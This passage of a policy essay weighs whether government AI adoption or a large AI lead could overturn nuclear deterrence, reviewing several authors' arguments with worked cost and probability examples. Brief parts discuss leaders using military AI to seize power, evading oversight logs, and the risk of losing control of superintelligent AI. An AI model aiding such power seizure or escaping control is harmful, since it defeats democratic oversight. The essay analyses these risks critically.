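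The claim about data is the weakest part of the argument. Much of the data the US military recorded over those two decades came from fighting insurgents, which may be poor preparation for a naval war with China. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine has shown how to build AI into drone operations and that the United States is still learning. Other countries therefore probably have battlefield data that the Pentagon would like.

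### Horowitz on money and organisational change

Political scientists were studying how military innovations shift the balance of power long before frontier AI. The adoption-capacity theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains who gains from an innovation by how much money it takes and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganisation, so a state that could afford them could add them to its existing forces. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required substantial reorganisation.

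The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it valued the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for their guns. The Japanese and US navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the United States could end up like Britain, inventing a technology that others use better.

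The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy carrier warfare and failed, which suggests that an advantage in adoption can last. But most countries never tried, preferring submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten carriers. A state that falls behind in adopting a new way of fighting may therefore still find a cheaper way to counter it.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that some uses will spread through a military much more easily than others. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten anyone's rank or career, but swarms of cheap drones could lower the standing of the fighter pilots who dominate the Air Force. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks,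 using autonomous drones as a case study. According to a summary of the paper by the research organisation GovAI, AI is playing a growing part in intelligence analysis and decision support, but spreading it further could be harder, especially in physical systems. By this standard, giving three million people access to a chatbot is easier than adopting AI in physical systems.

### Ding on general-purpose technologies

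In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology more widely across its whole economy than they do. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and make other technologies more valuable. Ding argues that their spread depends most on "skill infrastructure", meaning education that gives many ordinary engineers a working knowledge of the technology.

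His best-known comparison is between Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects several reviews and a reply from Ding. Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that a lag of decades leaves politicians with little to act on. David Kang argues that population matters more, because China has four times as many people as the United States and could match the US economy with a quarter of the output per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China is still well behind on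 efficiency.

Hindsight is a smaller problem for AI than for most technologies, since about one person in ten worldwide was already using large models by early 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues. The lag is a more serious problem, because if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the adoption drive of 2026 might not produce benefits until the 2040s or later. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. An AI agent that writes software can help connect itself to old systems, which an electric motor could not do. How much time that saves may be the largest uncertainty in applying Ding's theory to AI.

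*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the theory to armed forces by comparing Britain and Russia. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had a weak electrical industry, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Its forces could adopt a single device but could not match Britain across radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and the electrical control of guns. The paper also examines how well Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, to check that Russia was not just bad at innovation in general.

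The paper also explains why the benefits arrive late. Factory owners gained very little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. This history supports Hegseth's instruction to redesign work around AI, but it suggests that a demonstration after six months will reveal little about the eventual benefit.

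Horowitz thinks commercial technology tends to spread quickly, which shrinks the advantage of moving first, although he allows that very high computing costs or secret military research could slow the process. Ding and Dafoe, by contrast, argue that countries that start behind may not catch up, because they lack the engineers and industry to use what they copy. Both views could be right about AI, since a rival can download a model in an afternoon but may need ten years to train people to use it well.

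### Procurement, intelligence and research

Pruet and colleagues write that AI could change relations between states by affecting their ability to project force, the resources that support national power, and their understanding of the world. Routine government work affects all three.

Procurement can turn a commercial product into one that works in a war. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut, and the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI provides access only through the cloud. Civilian customers have little reason to pay for models that run on a truck with no signal, so a military that wants them has to fund them. The Army began a project with that aim in March 2026.

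Better intelligence analysis could help a government notice threats sooner and enforce its own rules. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, imagines the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, using AI to monitor compliance automatically. If that caught more smuggled chips, it would directly slow a rival's AI programme. But the benefit depends on officials acting on what they learn, and finishing an analysis in minutes instead of days doesn't help if they still wait for next week's meeting to make a decision.

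Research funding probably has the largest potential effect and the longest delay. In a thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and new submarines would face technology their designers never planned for. The scenario assumes that sea trials speed up along with the thinking, and a government would still have to manufacture and deploy what its researchers invented.

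### When a government falls behind industry

Lizka Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, makes a different case for adoption, one that would hold even if the United States had no foreign rivals. She worries about a government less capable than the companies it has to oversee. When she wrote in April 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

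Vaintrob argues that such a government could not regulate well, because companies using AI would act faster than its staff could follow. It could not defend itself well either, because officials would have to find weaknesses in critical systems with poorer tools than attackers had. It would also negotiate badly, both with foreign governments over complicated agreements and with AI suppliers whose products it could not assess. Companies could use that ignorance to escape oversight or shape policy.

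She also thinks the gap may widen. If the best available AI doubled in capability every year (an invented rate), an agency that stayed two years behind would always have a quarter of the leaders' capability, but the absolute difference would double each year. Whether this matters depends on the task. A clerk processing routine forms may never need the best model, but an official looking for fraud by a company that has the best model might.

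A regulator can regulate a technology without using it heavily. Vaintrob accepts that governments also fail because of poor judgement, polarisation and short-sighted incentives, and AI will not fix these problems. Her case is strongest for a few technical offices, such as those that test AI models, secure networks or control exports, because their work involves keeping up with AI.

### Haste and dependence on a few firms

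A government that adopts AI too quickly may deploy unreliable systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon's capacity for testing has not kept pace with its 30-day target for new models. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures describe older models, but the danger does not depend on the exact rate. People are inclined to defer to a model that produces fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Staff who have seen unexplained failures may instead stop using the model altogether, and the rushed deployment would then have set adoption back.

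The department shows signs of strain. It missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, and by mid-August it had made no statement on their progress. The Government Accountability Office found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

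Hegseth replies that delay carries risks too. Vaintrob argues more convincingly that agencies that adopt AI slowly now will probably rush to adopt it later, during a crisis, with less time for testing and more dangerous models. But her argument supports steady adoption and does little to justify a fixed 30-day schedule for every use. Kane and Chaudhry themselves welcome the removal of old barriers and want the department to hire staff so that more offices can use AI safely. On that reading, money for testing is part of the cost of adoption.

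Dependence on suppliers is a related worry. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month they learned that they could disregard the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Those that had started removing the products had to guess which instruction would last. The Pentagon's answer is to buy from more companies and to require systems whose parts engineers can swap. In May it raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers protects it against a quarrel with any one company, but less so against a weakness they all share. Estes points out that they build general office tools, which may cope badly with deception, missing data and broken communications.

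### Power concentrated at home

AI that makes a state stronger abroad can also strengthen its leaders against their own citizens. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from July 2026, explains how this might happen. Governments have always needed many people to fight, spy and make arrests, and some of those people refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. In 2024, South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, leaders would no longer need their consent. AI could also make it easy to monitor a whole population and to prosecute political enemies. In the extreme case, a commander could use military AI to seize control of the country.

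Better alignment would not solve this problem, because an AI system that faithfully obeys its user will also obey a user who is staging a coup. Outsiders are not well placed to intervene either, because much of the work is secret, contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining data, and Congress often lacks the access and expertise to check what agencies do.

Forethought recommends safeguards on government use of AI rather than avoiding it. It proposes that agencies log their use of AI as federal records, that software alert a court or congressional committee to suspicious behaviour, and that developers train government models to follow the law as well as instructions. AI systems create records that other AI systems can search, so they could in principle be easier to audit than human officials. Forethought also wants legislatures and courts to use more AI. Vaintrob's analysis supports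 this wider adoption as part of the remedy, since she warns that an agency far ahead of the others in AI may gradually take over their responsibilities.

A leader who intends to abuse AI has good reason to switch off the logs and choose who receives the alerts, so these safeguards would have to be in place, and outside the executive's control, before anyone wanted to evade them. Deciding what the law requires can also be difficult, and under an "any lawful use" contract the government makes that judgement first. Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow adoption, and considers this a real drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Automatic logging should barely slow an agency down, but the delay from requiring several people to authorise each use of autonomous force could matter in a fast-moving battle.

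### Why adoption alone gives only an edge

If the adoption argument is right, a state that puts AI to work sooner and more widely will gain an edge through faster planning, better intelligence, a more productive economy and fewer avoidable government mistakes. The argument does not imply a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival that falls behind in adoption still has its nuclear missiles. An essay in Lawfare points out that new military technology has usually given a temporary advantage before spreading to other states able to build it, and that AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) likewise describes AI as a long effort across a whole society, unlike a project to build a nuclear weapon.

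The argument needs further premises to show that government adoption could give a state a decisive advantage. The leading state's advantage would have to become very large before others could copy or counter it. It would also have to include a way to cancel a nuclear rival's second-strike capability. And the state's leaders would need enough time, and enough confidence in untested systems, to use the advantage.

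The first of these premises is in tension with the adoption argument's starting point. Adoption is supposed to decide the contest because rivals' models are only months apart, but an overwhelming lead is less likely if the models stay that close. Someone who expects one country's AI to pull far ahead can still favour rapid adoption, since even a greatly superior model has no effect until people use it. But that is a different argument, in which the advantage comes mainly from the size of the AI lead.

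## The argument that a large AI lead could become decisive

Several writers expect one country to gain such a large lead in AI that its rivals could neither copy nor counter the resulting weapons. They think this lead could overturn nuclear deterrence. Most of them have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, but Govind Pimpale's argument requires only AI that makes military hardware much cheaper.

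### Aschenbrenner's route from research to war

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started much of the current debate in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he begins with AI that can do an AI researcher's job. People do that job entirely on computers, so AI could take it over without robots or laboratories.

He then estimates how many of these artificial researchers there could be. At 2024 prices, the tens of millions of AI chips he expected by 2027 could produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the thinking of nearly 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading company in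 2024.

Progress would not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, because they would all share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck and assumes progress would be only ten times faster. By his estimate, better algorithms were already making AI about three times as efficient each year. Ten years of that progress in a single year would multiply efficiency by about 100,000, roughly the increase from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4.

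The best objection he has heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra research effort is so valuable. This is plausibly because academics have few chips. If so, the supply of chips may limit progress more than the supply of researchers, and the speed-up could be well below ten times.

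In the next stage, superintelligent AI would solve robotics. Factories would first use AI to direct human workers, then use robots to build more robots, and Aschenbrenner thinks economies could then grow by 30% a year or more. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later essay in the series, extends the argument to war. Militaries might make a century of progress in less than a decade. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He calls this advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks a lead of one to three years would be enough, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved fast enough.

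His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. This is good evidence that better technology can defeat a large army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is an example only of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call subnuclear dominance.

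Aschenbrenner's missile defence example has a similar weakness. He points out that Israel, the United States and their allies stopped about 99% of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. The remaining 1% would be three missiles. Israel could withstand those because they carried conventional explosives, but three nuclear warheads could have destroyed three cities.

It is also unclear which country the industrial stage would favour. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that rapid progress through software alone would concentrate power in the United States, whereas an expansion across the whole industrial base would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. A country with the best AI but too little electricity and too few factories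 might design interceptors much faster than it could build them.

Aschenbrenner accepts that unknown limits and frictions could slow all this down. He wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years, partly so that they have time to pause for safety work. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China a deal in which they would share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in its affairs, and China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. He has since founded an AI investment fund, according to Aalborg University, so he now has a financial interest in rapid progress.

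Part of his first stage has happened. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. The industrial expansion, which the military conclusion depends on, is still a forecast.

### Superweapons and a lead for democracies

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "superweapon" for a breakthrough that would give one state sweeping power over its rivals. They describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", so a rival that countered one new weapon would soon face another. One of their examples is a "fog of war machine" that produces deceptions so elaborate that an adversary cannot tell what is happening.

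They also allow for weapons nobody has thought of yet. This is reasonable, since people in 1930 could not have listed the weapons of 1960. But unknown inventions could just as easily help the side trying to preserve its ability to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present the superweapons they describe as possibilities. They do not recommend racing to build them, because they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries.

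Amodei is more worried about who develops powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped that democracies might turn superior AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagines one country's military controlling 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

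He considers whether nuclear weapons would protect other countries against such an opponent and is "not totally sure" that they would. The opponent might use AI to find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also win without disabling the weapons. A takeover by propaganda and surveillance might never reach a point at which a nuclear response made sense, and a government might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones. Calculations of how many warheads would survive an attack don't account for these ways deterrence could fail.

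Amodei concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. This is a good reason for nuclear-armed democracies to protect their forces better, as he recommends, but it is not evidence that deterrence would fail.

He also thinks an AI lead may compound, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He therefore wants to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, though he expects this to gain a few years at most. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and defend one another. Anthropic has argued that democracies should build the most capable systems first. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially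 if restrictions held them back.

Amodei has since put more weight on caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation in November. He still worries about China, however. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, given that manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too.

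### Pimpale's argument from cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most concrete answer to that question. Pimpale, now a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker would have to do to disarm a nuclear rival. Four are familiar: destroying submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercepting whatever survives. The attacker would also have to prevent the rival from launching on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Finally, the attacker's leaders would have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

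His argument runs as follows:

1. Each of these tasks is physically possible, and deterrence has held because doing all of them at the necessary scale costs too much.
2. Much of the cost of aerospace hardware is intellectual labour, such as design, testing, management and paperwork.
3. By the mid-2030s, AI will be able to do most of that labour.
4. The leading country's costs will fall, while those of a rival without comparable AI will stay about the same.
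5. The leader can then afford the satellites, missiles and interceptors it needs, and the rival cannot afford to keep its own forces safe.

Pimpale's argument assumes AI that works very fast, without breaks, and can do most programming and routine office work, while people still run experiments and meet customers. It does not assume any progress in robotics. His longer essay sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and considers only the United States and China capable of attempting it. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a working capability, which would be useful only if the lead lasted that long.

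History partly supports the first step. According to Pimpale, the United States abandoned Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan to put large numbers of interceptors in orbit, because of its cost. But he also thinks an attacker would need underwater drones to follow submarines continuously, and he says the difficulty of operating them autonomously holds them back today. More money for research might solve this technical problem, but nobody can be sure in advance.

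The nuclear taboo is even harder to weigh against the benefits of an attack. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which could cut expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Some leaders might be more willing to consider such an attack, while others might object to any nuclear attack or doubt the estimate.

### The cost-exchange example

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10. If one country adds 100 missiles for $100 million, its opponent has to spend $1 billion to stop them, which makes adding missiles a cheap way to preserve deterrence.

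Now suppose AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. The ratio falls to 0.1, and the opponent can stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million. The country relying on missiles would run out of money long before the country building interceptors.

If AI divides the leader's costs by *a* and the rival's costs by *b*, the ratio in this example becomes

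10 × *b* / *a*

Interceptors would be cheaper than missiles only if *a* were more than ten times *b*. Pimpale assumes in his figures that the leader's costs fall a hundredfold and the rival's not at all. Yet in the same article he predicts that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The richer country would then have the advantage, which might be enough for the United States against Russia but much less clearly against China. In his longer essay he expects costs to fall by "orders of magnitude", which would make the interceptor cheaper than the missile if the rival's costs hardly changed.

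The rival's own AI matters just as much. If it halved the rival's costs, the leader would need to cut its own more than twentyfold. If both countries cut their costs tenfold, the ratio would be back at 10, with cheaper weapons on both sides. The argument therefore depends on the gap between the two countries' AI, and deterrence would not break down in this way if both had very capable AI.

### What the company accounts support

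Pimpale uses the published accounts of two US launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost is intellectual labour. Research and development took 28–48% of their spending. Overheads such as finance, legal work and business development took another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% went on producing what they sold, including technicians, manufacturing and test engineers, materials and components.

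Even if AI made research, development and overheads free, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31–51% of their current costs, so their total costs would fall by a factor of only about two to three. To reduce total costs tenfold, they would also have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

Pimpale thinks this is possible because production also includes office work, and suppliers' prices cover the same kinds of labour. His example is the star tracker, a device that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and most of the difference pays for development and testing. He expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork and needs workers with security clearances.

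The star tracker is a good example of a price far above the cost of materials, but its price is high partly because manufacturers sell few of them and have to recover their development costs from those sales. A government that ordered tens of thousands would spread those costs over many more units even without AI, and its rival could do the same. Research would also make up a smaller share of the cost of a mass-produced interceptor than it does of costs at a young launch company, so AI could save less.

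He also cites a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. This ranking suggests AI could help with much of the work, but it does not measure how far prices would fall.

Pimpale's argument therefore combines some evidence with several forecasts:

| Premise | Status | Basis |
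|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a major nuclear deterrent has cost too much | Partly evidence | Past missile defence plans were too expensive, but technical and political obstacles also existed |
| Intellectual labour is a large part of aerospace costs | Evidence | Accounts of two launch companies |
| AI can do most programming | Largely evidence | AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies |
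| AI will do most hardware engineering by the mid-2030s | Forecast | Progress in other fields, and AI companies' early work on engineering |
| Costs will fall far enough to reverse the cost-exchange ratio | Forecast | Possible savings throughout the supply chain |
| The rival will not make similar savings | Forecast | A future AI lead much larger than the seven months Pimpale estimates now |
| The leader can finish before the rival adapts | Forecast | Pimpale's estimate of two to five years |

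The forecast about engineering could be too cautious, given how quickly AI took over programming. In his longer essay, Pimpale says that current models are poor at physical reasoning, but he attributes this to a lack of training data, which companies could pay to collect. He acknowledges that even with unlimited intelligence, progress would eventually have to wait for experiments. A team that designed an interceptor overnight would still have to build and test it.

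### Conditions for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine what a country would need in order to win a race to superintelligence. They accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that the same assumptions make racing dangerous. On their account, all of the following would have to hold:

- **A sudden leap.** Military capability has to jump so quickly that other states cannot keep pace with projects of their own.
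- **A broken deterrent.** The new capability has to remove a nuclear power's credible threat to retaliate.
- **No successful interference.** Rivals must not steal the technology, or attack the project before it is complete.
- **Control of the AI.** The country has to keep control of a system that could defeat the world's strongest militaries.
- **Survival of its own political system.** The few people in charge of the AI must not use it to seize power at home.

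Pimpale's scenario does not require superintelligence, so losing control of the AI is a less obvious danger. The first and third conditions are harder to meet, however. The leader in his scenario spends years building satellites and interceptors on a scale that rivals would probably notice. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual route like this is unlikely to succeed, because the losing side would foresee the result and advances would spread across borders.

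Pimpale considers how a rival country could respond. It could build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, but each one might cost more than the leader spends to defeat it. It could sabotage the leader's AI, but this would work only if it acted early. It could propose a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign. He admits that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than building a defence, but expects the leader's better AI to defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next.

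The leader would also have to decide how much to reveal. If it announced what it could do, the rival might give in without a war, but would have time to look for countermeasures. If it kept the capability secret, it would get no concessions until it disclosed or used it, and one successful spy could ruin the plan.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race them. The country might hide its progress, which would be difficult for a project that uses so much energy, equipment and specialist labour. Or its rivals might not attack because they thought they could still win the race. That would require a close race, in which no country has the large lead that the argument depends on.

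These five conditions are linked. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. A very large AI lead could make several of them more likely at once, so the true chance might be higher. But a larger lead would also give rivals a stronger reason to attack before it grew further.

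## The argument that nuclear deterrence will hold

Several deterrence scholars doubt that even a large AI lead would let one nuclear power disarm another. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made the fullest recent case for this view in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and developed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The essay also appeared on the Bulgarian news site Fakti as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025).

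People who make this argument accept that AI could help an attacker find weapons, break into networks and improve missile defences. But they think the attacker would need to be nearly certain of stopping every weapon at once, and could not rehearse the attack. The defender would also respond, often with cheap and simple measures. Even a very good first-strike capability might gain its owner little, because crises between nuclear powers depend more on resolve than on the balance of forces.

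### Near certainty against every weapon

A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, so one survivor would probably be enough to rob the attacker of any meaningful victory. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

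0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

That leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives. For a 99% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each. If the rival also has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of complete success falls from about 60% to about 22%.

But the outcomes would probably not be independent. Submarines in one navy share designs and routines, so a breakthrough in tracking could expose all ten, and an error in the tracking software could cause it to miss them all. The extreme case is a method that has a 95% chance of finding every submarine and a 5% chance of finding none.

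| | Independent outcomes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying all ten | 60% | 95% |
| Usual result if the attack fails | One or two survive | All ten survive |
| Warheads left in that case | Up to 200–400 | Up to 2,000 |
| Average number of surviving submarines | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 60% figure therefore exaggerates how hard complete success would be for an attacker with one excellent method, and it also understates how bad a failure could be. That attacker would run a one-in-twenty risk of facing the whole submarine fleet, which is an unattractive gamble.

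*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, explains how such a shared failure could happen. Some of the data about an enemy's forces will be faulty, including data the enemy has planted. Analysts need a theory about which data to ignore, and collecting more data cannot settle that question, because the new data may be just as unreliable. If the theory is wrong, every estimated location that relies on it is suspect.

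Success against one kind of weapon is more plausibly independent of success against another, since a method that finds submarines will not necessarily find truck-mounted launchers. If the attacker had a separate method for submarines, launchers and silos, and each had an independent 95% chance of working against all its targets and otherwise worked against none, there would be about a one in seven chance that at least one part of the force survived intact.

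Geist also argues that no computer could assemble a complete picture of the battlefield in time, because each extra piece of data adds more work than better hardware can handle. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case, and that approximate answers can take far less computing. An approximate picture would be good enough for most battles, though perhaps not for an attacker that must find every submarine.

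### An attack nobody can rehearse

Lalwani imagines someone telling the US president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis. A cyberattack on nuclear command and control would involve the same uncertainty. Testing it on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear war, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system.

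An attacker can still test some parts of its plan. Its navy can follow foreign submarines in peacetime and try its software on its own boats. It cannot observe the tactics and decoys that a rival is saving for a war, or check that thousands of steps will work together. Good peacetime results might justify fairly high confidence, but they could not show whether the chance of success was 95% or 99.9%. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, and the attacker cannot run any.

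Lin notes that the defender has an advantage here. It knows its own forces, so it can simulate an attack on them and see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to guess what the defender has learned.

All this makes a first strike a bad bet, but leaders might not recognise this. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) says that people tend to overrate a technology early in its life and may underrate it later. He is discussing AI inside nuclear systems, such as attack-warning software, which developers would have to train on simulated data because there is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks. A president looking at an AI system's map of enemy launchers could be overconfident in the same way. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) likewise warns that a leader who believed in a large military AI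 lead "might feel invincible".

### The defender's response

A threatened state does not need AI as good as the attacker's. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that it could hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, all of which would give the attacker more places to search or hit. The defender only has to create serious doubt about part of the attack, because the attacker needs every part to succeed. A state could also build more weapons. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

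Militaries have adapted to similar threats before. Lin writes that when defences began to threaten ballistic missiles, countries put several warheads on each missile and added devices to help them get through. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it and flew low.

New technology can also help both sides. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examined small satellites, hypersonic weapons, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies over the next 10 to 20 years. Large groups of small satellites could help an attacker track mobile launchers, but they could also replace the few big satellites that warn a defender of an attack, and they would be harder to destroy. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that no state is likely to gain a lasting advantage over a technologically advanced rival in limiting damage, because a state that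 falls behind in one field will try to compensate in another. Their conclusion does not rule out a temporary advantage, which might be enough for a leader prepared to use it quickly.

The Cold War shows that a defender can adapt quickly in one area and slowly in another. *History, Strategy, and Technology* (Long, 2026) describes the Soviet nuclear force of 1962 as small and far too vulnerable. By the end of the decade it was roughly as large as the American force and much more likely to survive an attack. But in 1980 the Soviet Union still lagged far behind in satellites for early warning and intelligence, and American dominance under the sea began to erode, modestly, only at the very end of the Cold War. Despite brilliant scientists and high stakes, the Soviet Union failed to close important gaps for decades. Yet the United States never became able to disarm it, probably because it had several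 kinds of weapon and did not need every kind to be safe from attack.

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that protecting a nuclear arsenal has become far harder, which challenges the basis for confidence in deterrence. If they are right, states will have to work harder to keep their forces safe, and those with little money or few places to hide weapons will struggle first. Russia and China would be less vulnerable because they have plenty of territory and can afford to respond, provided they notice the danger in time.

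### Resolve and the value of a 95% solution

If AI let a state destroy 95% of a rival's nuclear weapons, the usual academic objection to a partial first strike would still apply. 80,000 Hours argues in its summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) that even such a strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. China, for example, has about 600 warheads, so about 30 would survive.

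According to AI Frontiers, China already deters the United States with about 16% as many warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have roughly 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea but little ability to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. In contests like these, the weaker state often has more at stake and will run greater risks.

Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, however. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts how Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, still attacked Russia's nuclear bombers with cheap drones. This counts against the view that nuclear threats are always credible, but it fits the idea of a contest of resolve, since Ukraine was fighting for its survival and Russia still had its missiles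 and submarines after the attack.

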